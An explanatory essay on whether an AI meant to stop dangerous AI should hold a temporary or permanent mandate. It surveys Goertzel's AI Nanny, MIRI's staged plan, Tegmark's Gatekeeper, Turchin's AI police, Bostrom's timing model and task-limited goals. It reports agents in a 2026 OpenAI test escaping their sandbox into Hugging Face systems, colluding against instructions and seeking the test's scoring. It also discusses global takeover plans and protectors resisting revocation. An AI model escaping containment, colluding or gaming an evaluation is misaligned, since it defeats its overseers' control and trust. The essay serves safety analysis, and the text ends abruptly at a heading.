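# Should an AI that stops dangerous AI have a temporary or a permanent mandate?

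## What is a protective AI, and what does its mandate specify?

A protective AI, or protector, is an AI system whose job is to prevent other AI systems from causing serious harm. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" of 2011 and Max Tegmark's later "Gatekeeper" are two proposals of this kind. Other proposals range from a specialised program that would hunt down a single runaway system to a machine that would police AI development worldwide. Some writers would give the protector the job permanently, and others want only a temporary stabiliser that keeps the world safe while people work out a lasting arrangement.

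Most of these proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They also depend on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Definitions of alignment differ on whose goals count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The difference matters for a protective AI because a powerful system that faithfully serves its owner may still give everyone else reason to fear it.

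### Why one safe AI is not enough

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight argues that if superhuman AI is dangerous by default, people must do more than build a safe one. They must also make sure that nobody builds an unsafe one "anywhere, forever". Dynomight is responding to the common argument that careful people can work out how to build a safe AI, so they should hurry up and do it. He or she accepts that they can, but considers a case where a careful developer solves alignment and builds an AI that would never hurt anyone. Somebody else sees how useful it is, builds another, and botches the safety work. Everyone dies, because the first AI was designed only to be harmless and not to stop dangerous ones.

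Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest alignment researchers, makes much the same argument in *AGI Ruin*, but adds a time limit. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by actors with less and less computing power. An agreement among the powerful actors to hold back would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the whole Earth. Yudkowsky argues that building a weak system wouldn't solve the problem either, comparing it to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

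The job is less clearly permanent than either writer suggests. The argument shows only that somebody must prevent an unsafe superintelligence for as long as one could be built and the world could not survive it. That period may never end if chips and know-how keep spreading, but it will end if defences improve until the world can withstand one bad system. Nobody knows which will happen, and much of the disagreement over how long a protector's mandate should last reflects different guesses about this.

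The danger has become less speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and some of them broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. The incident shows AI systems causing harm on a large scale with no human directing them, though it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) forecasts that other developers' models, including open-source ones, will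 soon have comparable capabilities.

A protector is only one possible response to dangerous AI. Governments could regulate the building of AI, try to keep the research secret, restrict the hardware, or watch everybody all the time. dynomight observes that such measures have little to do with the technical work of alignment and may be harder than it. People could also try to limit the damage that any one AI can do. To illustrate this, the essay borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from some glass, some metal and a battery. The inhabitants could abandon their cities and spread out. At the average population density of the continental United States, only about 1,200 people would live within the three-kilometre zone of heavy damage from the most powerful American warhead. Each explosion would still be terrible, but civilisation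 of some sort would survive. An AI, unlike a bomb, can plan around such defences. If people split into separate cells of five million to contain engineered plagues, an AI much cleverer than they are could design a plague that birds carry.

One reader who replied to the essay concluded instead that prevention is hopeless in the long run, and that bans mostly hamper scrupulous builders while the unscrupulous evade them. The reader argued that the effort should go into tracking new pathogens, guarding radioactive materials and generally making society harder to hurt. The point about evasion is fair against laws that nobody can enforce, but weaker against a protector that could find the evaders. The reader's confidence in resilience is also hard to justify against an adversary that can look for whatever the defenders forgot.

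Some people propose a guardian, an AI so safe that it will hurt no one and so capable that it will stop the dangerous AIs that come later. This is the only response in which learning to build safe AI also solves the problem of those later systems. dynomight doubts that it can work, because many ways of making an AI safe also make it weaker. A guardian with limited abilities will be outwitted by a rival without those limits. If it can only follow orders, it will lose to one that pursues goals independently. If it can only answer questions, or has little access to the world, it cannot intervene at all. Anyone who still builds a strong guardian has three options. They can tell it to stop everyone else from building new AIs by whatever means necessary, hope that its head start is so long that no rival ever catches up, or hope that it can be made safe without making it less effective.

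Those defeats all assume that the rival is already running at full strength. A protector has a much easier task if it steps in while people are still planning the rival and gathering the chips and engineers to build it, but it then has to interfere with people who haven't yet harmed anybody. How strong a protector must be therefore depends partly on what its makers allow it to do, and when.

### Tasks, sovereigns and pivotal acts

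Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AIs into types by what they do and how much they decide for themselves. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that despite the grand name, an AI that did an ordinary office job on its own judgement would count as a sovereign. A genie is also commonly called a task AI. According to *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, a task AI's orders must be ones it can finish within a limited region of space and time and with limited effort. "Paint this car pink" is such an order, but "make the world as pink as possible" isn't, because more effort always yields more pink.

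Bostrom warns that there is little difference between a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign, which acts on an open-ended mandate. A genie told to keep the world free of unsafe AI would never finish, so it would never return for another command. It would also have to decide for itself what counts as unsafe, and keep deciding as technology changes. That one command would make it very like a sovereign.

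Yudkowsky calls an action that would get the world out of danger a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry keeps the definition strict because people are tempted to stretch it to cover whatever they are working on. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, despite its great benefit, because the race to build superintelligence would continue as before. Preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences does qualify, and in what the entry calls "the nice case", this would be only temporary and would do only acceptable collateral damage.

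Yudkowsky's stock example in *AGI Ruin* is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI developers use to train and run their systems. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how much power an AI would need to stop every other AI project on Earth. He also claims that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning that any AI able to stop those projects would be too powerful for weakness to keep it safe. He bases this claim on a long search that has failed to find such an act, and someone may still find one. Even so, the claim is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that a protective AI with a short job could also have limited power.

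Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones disastrous. The dealing continues until an ace turns up. A joker that permanently kept every ace from appearing would be enormously significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, even though the game went on. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 per cent would be neither significant nor pivotal. A permanent protector is like the joker. A temporary one has to improve the odds among the remaining aces. If people don't use the extra time to do this, for instance by solving alignment, the protector only delays the same cards by a few years.

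### The parts of a mandate

A protective AI needs a much more detailed mandate than "stop dangerous AI". The mandate has to specify what the AI must prevent, what methods it may use, whose authority it acts under, how long its job lasts, what ends the job, and what happens afterwards.

A mandate's scope is the range of systems, activities and means of intervention it covers. Much depends on how the protective AI's makers describe what it must prevent. An order to stop any training run above a certain size mainly requires measurement. An order to stop unsafe AI requires it to judge safety in cases its makers never saw, and an order to stop AI from doing serious harm also requires a theory of harm. The mandate could limit the AI to watching and reporting to a human authority, or it could also allow it to switch off data centres or use force. Dynomight's scenario gives some idea of where "whatever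 means necessary" can lead. The guardian ends up in full control of all weapons systems and free to release viruses of its own as an antidote to an engineered plague.

A protective AI's mandate can be bounded or indefinite. A bounded mandate ends on a set date, when a stated condition is met, or when an authorised body ends it. An indefinite mandate has no planned end. A mandate without an end date can still be bounded if somebody has both the right to withdraw it and the practical power to enforce the withdrawal. Conditions are trickier than dates because someone has to declare that they have been met. If a mandate lasts "until alignment is solved" and the protective AI makes that declaration, the AI decides when its own job is over.

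Giving people authority over a protective AI creates a problem that better engineering would not remove. Arbital describes it as moral hazard: users of a task AI hold great power and are tempted to misuse it for as long as they use the AI, whereas with a sovereign, people are tempted mainly while they are building it. A tightly controlled protector is safer in one respect, but much then depends on whoever controls it, whether that is a company, a government or a treaty organisation.

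The last part of the mandate is the successor, the AI system or human institution that takes over when the mandate ends. If the protective AI's makers don't specify one, the protection lapses, and careless developers face no more obstacles than they did before the mandate began.

Two instructions that sound like versions of the same thing come apart once someone fills in the details.

| Part of the mandate | "Stop this project this year" | "Prevent all unsafe AI for ever" |
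|---|---|---|
| What to prevent | One training run at a known site | Any unsafe AI by any builder, including kinds that nobody has yet imagined |
| Means | Cutting off the site's power, for example | Whatever it takes to beat evasions that nobody can list in advance |
| Duration | Until 31 December | Unlimited |
| End condition | The date, or the closure of the project | None |
| Authority | The government that gave the order | Governments that do not exist yet, or the protector itself |
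| Successor | Ordinary law | None planned |

For the mandates in the left-hand column, people have already made the hard judgement that a project is dangerous, and the AI only has to act on it. Making that judgement is most of the AI's task under the mandates in the right-hand column. But the narrower mandates on the left don't solve the second system problem, because another project can start in another country, or the same one can restart later.

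### Duration and scope are separate choices

That example changes both the scope and the duration of the mandate. The two can vary separately, though discussions of protective AI often assume that a short mandate is also a narrow one. A protector could have a permanent mandate that only allows it to keep AI systems away from the controls of nuclear weapons. It could also have a brief but broad mandate, such as shutting down every large data centre on Earth for ninety days and then stopping.

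*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines emergency responses to a single rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. One option is a specialised "tool AI", whose mandate would be about as narrow and brief as a protective AI's could be. The alternatives are a worldwide internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that wrecks electronics. Both would be quick but not narrow. A brief action can also have effects that last for years. Burning all GPUs, for example, might take a week, but the protection would last until someone rebuilt the factories.

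The longer a mandate lasts, the more change the protector is exposed to, including new technology, new governments and the deaths of the people who wrote its instructions. Widening the mandate means the protector needs more power and more judgement from the first day, and setting an end date doesn't reduce that need. Even the ninety-day protector needs enough power on its first day to override every government and company that owns a large data centre. If something has gone wrong with its goals, it still has that power on day ninety-one, when those governments and companies ask it to stop.

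## Which proposals set an end to the protection, and why?

Only one of the main proposals for a protective AI sets a deadline. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and software entrepreneur, would have his AI Nanny give up control of the world within 200 years. Other writers tie the end to a condition, leave it vague, or plan no end. *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate has taken place, allows for versions of Goertzel's idea in which the nanny could hold back superintelligence for a set time, until certain conditions hold, or permanently.

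### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel proposes a machine to protect people from themselves and their technology, "not forever, but just for a while". He writes that he wants the Singularity "yesterday". Futurists use this term for the point when machines outgrow human understanding and start changing the world faster than anyone can follow. But he argues that nobody knows how to bring about a good Singularity, and meanwhile AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology keep making it easier to do enormous damage. He calls the machine a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away.

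Goertzel calls the machine "mildly superhuman", but he means that it would be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, class it as a form of superintelligence, which seems fair. It would have access to online and offline surveillance systems worldwide and control a vast force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. Installing it would require either one party to act without permission or powerful governments to cooperate more than they did when he wrote.

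The nanny would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve a set of built-in goals:

- It has a strong inhibition against altering those goals.
- It has a strong inhibition against rapidly altering its own general intelligence.
- It must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
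- It must prevent the development of any technology that would threaten its ability to do the rest.
- It has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- It must keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

This is a much bigger job than stopping dangerous AI, which the list never mentions by name. Goertzel admits that the sketch is simplified. He doesn't rank the goals, and some of them conflict. The nanny has to suppress any technology that threatens its control, but it also has to hand that control to a more intelligent AI, which someone must first develop. If most people in year 199 want the nanny to stay, the rule against unpopular actions forbids the handover that another rule requires. The wording also doesn't require the more intelligent AI to be friendly.

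Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years "somewhat arbitrary" and says he chose it for convenience of discussion. It isn't clear how firm he means it to be. "Within 200 years" should allow an early handover, but when an imagined critic supposes that people learn to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, Goertzel accepts that they would have to wait another 180. He recommends patience, since the nanny would be keeping everyone alive and fairly happy. The date also works more like a review than a limit. If the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years, he would consider launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

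He rests the case for building a nanny on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will be less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off disasters.
4. A nanny is significantly easier to build than anything with a predictably high chance of starting a good Singularity.
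5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel regards the first four as factual claims that are likely to be true, although critics reply that a safe nanny would be nearly as hard to build as a fully friendly AI. The last is a value judgement, and it is the only one that makes the nanny temporary. Destruction is becoming easier and oversight weaker, with no foreseeable end to either trend, so if these trends justify a nanny today, they will justify one even more in two centuries. In Goertzel's proposal, a more intelligent AI takes over after 200 years and presumably continues the protection.

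A year later Goertzel was less committed to an end date. His paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes a nanny that would either delay the Singularity until people understood it better or forestall it "eternally". He was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no Singularity arrives in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people, or human-level AIs, have given up trying to create one. A nanny is one plausible way for that to happen. Removing the handover from the 2011 list of goals would make the nanny permanent.

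### MIRI's staged plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, would end the protection once humanity reaches a certain stage. In 2017 it described how it thought the arrival of advanced AI was most likely to go well. First, a careful project with a lead over its rivals builds a "minimal aligned AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The operators then give this AGI a few concrete science and engineering tasks and use the results to end the acute risk period, the time during which someone could destroy the world by building advanced AI.

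A stable period follows, in which people decide on long-run goals without facing that danger. They might use it to improve their own judgement and to solve alignment for AIs that act entirely on their own. They commit to a particular future only after that. MIRI put this step last because it thought that very little could yet be said with confidence about the best long-run future, and that hurried, irreversible choices about it would probably be catastrophic.

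In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, MIRI explained that "minimal" meant the least capability, not the least alignment work, as some readers had thought. Developers should still make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety, but they should limit its abilities because each further one they have to align brings new ways to fail. MIRI also denied that it planned to build such a system itself. The steps were what it would be least surprised to see if things turned out well. The project's leaders would need moral humility, which MIRI described as "not rushing ahead to implement every idea that sounds good to them".

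The protector does much less in MIRI's proposal than in Goertzel's. It finishes its tasks, and the resulting technology is supposed to keep the world safe while people think. MIRI did not name the technology, but the choice matters. Burning all the GPUs, for instance, might not give people enough time. A monitoring system would need someone or something to operate it for the whole stable period, so the world would still have a standing guardian.

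This plan fits Yudkowsky's hope that an AI would block hostile superintelligences only temporarily. Another of the pivotal acts listed in Arbital suggests how short the stable period might be. A task AI could scan the brains of, say, fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment. At that speed, 200 years of thought takes a little over a week. The copies might not succeed, and other people would still need time to check and debate the work, but a fixed term of two centuries seems oddly long by comparison.

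MIRI has since replaced the AI in its plan with an international agreement, but kept the condition for ending the protection. The agreement would halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems drastically better and can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless users. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it had long put more hope in some AI-based answer than in a treaty, because the difficulties of a treaty were so obvious. It changed its position after its hopes for alignment research fell further and politicians and the public turned out to be more willing to listen than it had expected. If governments won't agree to a halt, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

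MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. But it concedes that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume. Nate Soares, who previously ran MIRI, suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on copying human brains into computers or making people smarter. He thought this would be far less risky and that it would be much easier to tell whether the work had succeeded.

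### Protectors with no planned end

In Max Tegmark's Gatekeeper scenario, one of twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, a superintelligence has a narrow, permanent mandate. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises its goal as interfering as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. In this future, people have plenty of helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence, and some people have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

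The Gatekeeper's modest-sounding goal thus has very large effects. "As little as necessary" sets no upper limit on interference, because the amount needed depends on how hard people try to get round it and how easy the technology has become. If a hobbyist could one day build a superintelligence at home, preventing that might take a great deal of interference. Tegmark's list also includes "1984", in which a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently curtails progress. The two futures differ mainly in whether an AI or a human state does the watching, and perhaps in how many other goals the watcher has.

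In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophes, calls for "temporary ways" to prevent superintelligence but never says when they should end. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and he thinks Goertzel's nanny would itself be too clever to control easily. He would replace it with "AI police", a worldwide surveillance system that runs on narrow AI, programs good at one kind of job, such as recognising faces or finding hidden connections in databases. It would watch every laboratory capable of illegal AI research and try to identify dangerous people before they acted.

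Turchin describes the plan in four steps. First, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the United States or China, gains a decisive advantage through narrow AI and recognizes it. Second, it uses that advantage, which may last no more than a year, to take over the world. Third, it sets up the AI police. Fourth, it either bans advanced AI research or lets it advance slowly by some safe path. Turchin stresses that he isn't recommending the plan, and warns that the takeover could start a world war or leave a corrupt global dictatorship in charge. He was writing when narrow AI was advancing quickly and general AI lagged behind. That is no longer so, and the opportunity he described may be gone.

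Turchin leaves open whether the police should be permanent, enforcing a ban, or temporary, while research continues safely. He sees problems with both. A world government without advanced AI may fail to foresee later dangers, and one that develops it would face the control problem again. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green rank AI nannies by intelligence, from a simple surveillance network that enforces a ban up to Goertzel's design. The simpler ones are probably easier to control, but they can only prevent dangerous AI, so someone else has to work out when it is safe to end the protection.

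| Proposal | What the protector does | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny, 2011 | Watches the world, suppresses threatening technologies, works to abolish disease and scarcity | Up to 200 years, perhaps renewed | The date, with a more intelligent AI taking over |
| Goertzel's permanent version, 2012 | Uses similar powers to prevent a Singularity | For ever | Nothing |
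| MIRI's staged plan, 2017 | Completes a few tasks that end the acute risk period | As long as the tasks take | Completion; people then choose long-run goals in a stable period |
| Tegmark's Gatekeeper | Prevents another superintelligence with as little interference as possible | For ever | Nothing |
| Turchin's AI police | Finds and stops unauthorised AI research and other global risks | Not stated | Perhaps a safe path to advanced AI |
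| MIRI's proposed halt, 2024 | No protective AI; governments enforce a treaty | Open-ended | Far better understanding, and AI that people can keep secure |

### The price of waiting

If a friendly superintelligence could cure most diseases, then in every year that the protection delays it, people die whom it could have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how many years of delay are justified. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

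His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. On these assumptions, a protector that permanently prevented the launch would greatly reduce life expectancy unless disaster was almost certain.

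For a temporary protector, the useful result is Bostrom's formula for the best length of wait:

t* = (1/r) × ln [ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1 in 1,400) afterwards. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. If a launch today carries a 50 per cent risk and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about nine years. A wait of 200 years is best only if a launch today would almost certainly kill everyone and safety research has nearly stopped.

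Goertzel's nanny changes this calculation because it is supposed to abolish disease and involuntary death while people wait. If it brought m₀ down to m₁, the denominator would fall to zero and the best wait would grow without limit. These medical duties might make a 200-year wait bearable. A protector that only blocked other AIs would give people much less reason to wait, because about 12 billion people would die in 200 years at today's rate.

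Bostrom considers a similar case, in which the death rate drops just as AGI becomes possible. He finds that the best pause gets longer, but usually not dramatically, because his fuller models also include how much better life might become and how much people prefer to benefit sooner. He argues that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch eventually, provided that safety kept improving.

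The fuller models also bear on what a protector should forbid. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working AGI that they can examine and test, and to slow down within about a year. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly up to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A Gatekeeper that stops anyone from building the dangerous system would also prevent the research most likely to make the Gatekeeper unnecessary. MIRI would answer that such a system may be lethal before anyone deploys it, in which case Bostrom's pause would come too late.

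The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, though Bostrom's earlier work had stressed the enormous number who might live in the far future. Häggström also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. He suggests that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

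Bostrom says in a forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out future generations. He had planned to cover them too, but says this work "might never get done", and that anyone who wants the best date overall would have to consider other factors. He also cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be worthwhile for all possible future people if they make extinction less likely. So the nine-year figure is no guide to what a protector should do for humanity as a whole, though it does show how much people would give up if they lived and died under a long mandate.

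Counting future people strengthens the case for a long wait, but not for an endless one. Turchin and his colleagues note that Bostrom's classification defines an existential risk as anything that keeps humanity from realising its full potential, even if everybody survives. A Gatekeeper that worked perfectly for ever would be an existential catastrophe by that standard. Their own standard is less demanding, and they accept a civilisation preserved in roughly its present form. Many people who have no ambition to colonise galaxies would probably agree with them.

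If a majority must agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, as Häggström demands, then a company or government presumably also needs people's consent to install a permanent protector. An end date reduces what people are asked to agree to, but a 200-year mandate would probably outlast everyone now alive unless the nanny AI's medicine extended their lives.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

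Goertzel answers only "Oops" when one of his imagined critics asks what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw in the idea shortly after the nanny started work, when people could no longer undo it.

This is a case of lock-in, an event after which an important feature of the long-run future can hardly change. An end date limits how long the damage lasts, since a flaw in a 200-year mandate lasts for 200 years and a flaw in an indefinite one may last as long as the AI does. But even if people found the flaw in the first week, they would have to live with it until the mandate ended. The end date also helps only if the flaw doesn't keep the AI from giving up control when the time comes.

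Ending the protection can also be irreversible. A protector that stays a year too long deprives people of a year of benefits, but one that leaves a year too early may let somebody build an AI that kills them all. It therefore seems wise to extend the mandate a little when in doubt, and there will be doubt every time the question comes up. Bostrom worries in a footnote that a pause people accepted as brief could become a "de facto permaban" in this way. He compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to go in, balks at the cold water, and is no keener a minute later.

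He expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. If a leading developer holds back to work on safety, its pause ends when a rival catches up. He worries more about cases with a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A successful protector removes its makers' rivals, so they can't count on competition to end the pause. A fixed end date would help, since nobody would have to overcome all the reasons for caution, but it may arrive when ending the pause isn't safe.

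Goertzel and MIRI both give ignorance about long-run goals as a reason to end the protection. Asked what happens after the 200 years, Goertzel replies that he has no idea, "and that's the whole point". His personal wish list includes several copies of himself, some of which would merge with powerful AIs, but he doesn't want to build that list into the nanny. He expects two centuries of research to give people a much better idea of what is possible. MIRI would likewise leave the large decisions to people who know more and aren't in a hurry.

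Even the Gatekeeper, which doesn't tell people how to live and only prevents another superintelligence, rules out every future that depends on one. Those futures include the cures that Bostrom hopes for and most of what Goertzel wants for his copies. People who don't know which future is best have a good reason not to rule those out forever. They need a mandate that somebody can really revoke, whether or not it has an end date.

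### If the danger never passes

The argument against setting any end is that the protector may be as necessary in its last year as in its first if chips and know-how keep spreading. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) argues that people should not build machines of this kind unless they can show them to be reliably stable and obedient. He would like people to have the wisdom to keep postponing them "indefinitely, until their safety and security can be guaranteed", but history makes him doubt that they do. If nobody can ever give such a guarantee, the postponement is permanent.

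Turchin assumes that a self-improving superintelligence cannot be made safe, so it is hard to explain why he calls the AI police "temporary". Nothing obvious could replace them. He may only mean that they would allow time to find a new solution, or to develop the later nanny he suggests, which would be based on human minds copied into computers.

In Bostrom's model, never launching is the best choice only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes little or no progress. Even the most pessimistic writers tend to accept only the first condition. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban on advanced AI because they think superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have unlimited duration, but that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually,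 after a long delay and with the help of people genetically engineered to be far cleverer than anyone alive today.

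## How do limits on time and scope change the goals the AI must be given?

An end date limits how long a protective AI works, but not how hard it tries before then. Its makers also need to give it a goal that it can reach and then stop pursuing, and such goals are surprisingly hard to write, even with a deadline.

### Goals that an AI can finish

Yudkowsky calls a goal with limits on time and scope a task. There must be a point beyond which spending more space, time or effort on it would add nothing. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* applies this test to subgoals too, because an AI with a modest task may still have a component that keeps making the AI's memory more efficient, with no stopping point.

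The entry's main example comes from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose Mickey sets a deadline of 1pm. The broomstick's utility, the score it tries to maximize on average, is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by then and 0 otherwise. This looks like a task because the cauldron takes up one corner of the workshop, nothing after 1pm affects the score, and no outcome scores higher than a full cauldron.

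A broomstick that maximises its expected utility will still flood the workshop. Its expected utility is the probability that the cauldron is full enough, which never reaches exactly 1 because its camera may be faulty or its memory wrong. If it is 99.9 per cent sure after the tenth bucket, and an eleventh would make it 99.99 per cent sure, then pouring the eleventh is the better choice. The same is true of every later bucket, though each adds less certainty. Mickey could add a small penalty for each bucket, which would eventually stop the pouring. But he would then have to set a penalty for everything else the broomstick might do to make sure the cauldron is full, such as building more broomsticks, and any action he forgot would carry no penalty.

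A satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets a set threshold, can avoid this. If the threshold is a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron, the broomstick can carry out a plan that is fairly sure to work and then stop. Arbital concludes that this goal seems to be a task, "so far as we know". But the goal also allows the broomstick to flood the workshop, because that plan passes the threshold too.

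### Guard duty

A protector has to keep succeeding for as long as its mandate lasts, so it can't complete one task and stop. Let h be the chance that an unsafe AI gets past it in any one year. If h stays constant and each year's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that no unsafe AI gets past it in T years is (1 − h)^T. For a 99 per cent chance of success over T years, h can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/T), which is roughly 1 per cent divided by T.

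| Length of mandate | Highest yearly risk that allows 99% success | Chance of success if the yearly risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | About 0.1% | 99% |
| 200 years | About 0.005% | 82% |
| 10,000 years | About 0.0001% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| For ever | No constant risk above zero | Zero |

A maximiser would tighten its control as far as it could under any of these mandates, because more control would always make success slightly more likely. A shorter mandate helps only if the AI is a satisficer, which can settle for a good enough chance of success. With a ten-year mandate, a satisficer can ignore the kind of failure that happens once in a thousand years, so inspecting the large data centres might be enough. To be as reliable over Goertzel's 200 years, it would have to make failure twenty times less likely in each year. It might then need to watch chip factories, private computers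 and everyone who knows how to train a large model, even if it had no desire for power.

A satisficer with a permanent mandate and a constant yearly risk has no acceptable plan, so its makers must decide what it does then. Doing nothing would provide no protection, and choosing the best plan it can find would make it a maximiser. A yearly risk that kept falling fast enough would solve this, but the AI would have to keep it falling for ever.

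Splitting a long mandate into short ones doesn't improve the odds of success. Twenty ten-year terms, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, give an 82 per cent chance over 200 years, the same as a single mandate with the same risk per decade. But short terms let people decide how much control is worth having. At each renewal, they can consider how much of a burden the inspections have been and choose between more risk and more intrusion. An AI with a single 200-year goal has to make that choice itself, and its goal gives it a reason to choose more intrusion.

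### After the deadline

Deadlines have the opposite fault of making the AI indifferent to everything that happens afterwards. The broomstick's score is final at 1pm, and Arbital points out that even the satisficing version could destroy the world after that, since its goal doesn't forbid it. It would have no particular reason to, but it would accept a plan with terrible later effects as readily as a harmless one.

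A goal that ends on a set date doesn't rule out plans that cause harm after that date. Suppose a protector AI must stop unsafe AI until 31 December 2036. It could persuade a reckless developer to wait by promising ten times as many chips on 1 January. It could also damage the electricity grid so badly that repairs take decades, or send out robot inspectors that nobody can recall. Each plan would achieve the goal, which doesn't rule out harmful side effects before the deadline either.

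Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, describes an AI that paints every car pink using tiny self-copying machines, which keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. He wants such an AI to have an abort button that stops the machines as well as the AI. He suggests calling a plan "abortable" if the AI can, at any moment, quickly change it into a plan with little effect on the world. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes a goal for the AI to switch to when somebody presses the button. This goal would reward the AI for safely abandoning all its earlier plans and actions with little disturbance. The entry suggests that this would be harder than getting an AI merely to switch itself off, and recommends working on the easier problem first.

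An AI that tries to switch itself off can still do a lot of damage. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores making shutdown an AI's main goal, so that an unexpectedly powerful system would turn itself off. He warns that the AI might achieve this by blowing up the world, or might first create other powerful AIs to make sure that it really had shut down. He would therefore have it shut down quickly and "gracefully", but admits that this is hard to specify precisely.

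The protector's goals therefore have to cover the condition it leaves the world in. For a ninety-day mandate, the goal might simply be to leave the world as it was, minus the dangerous projects. After 200 years, nobody could restore the world to its original state, and few people would want to. The makers of a long-lived protector would have to describe an acceptable world for people they will never meet, or let those people describe it when the mandate ends. Making a protector responsible for the years after its term also gives it a reason to stay in place when the term is over.

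### What people can leave open for ten years

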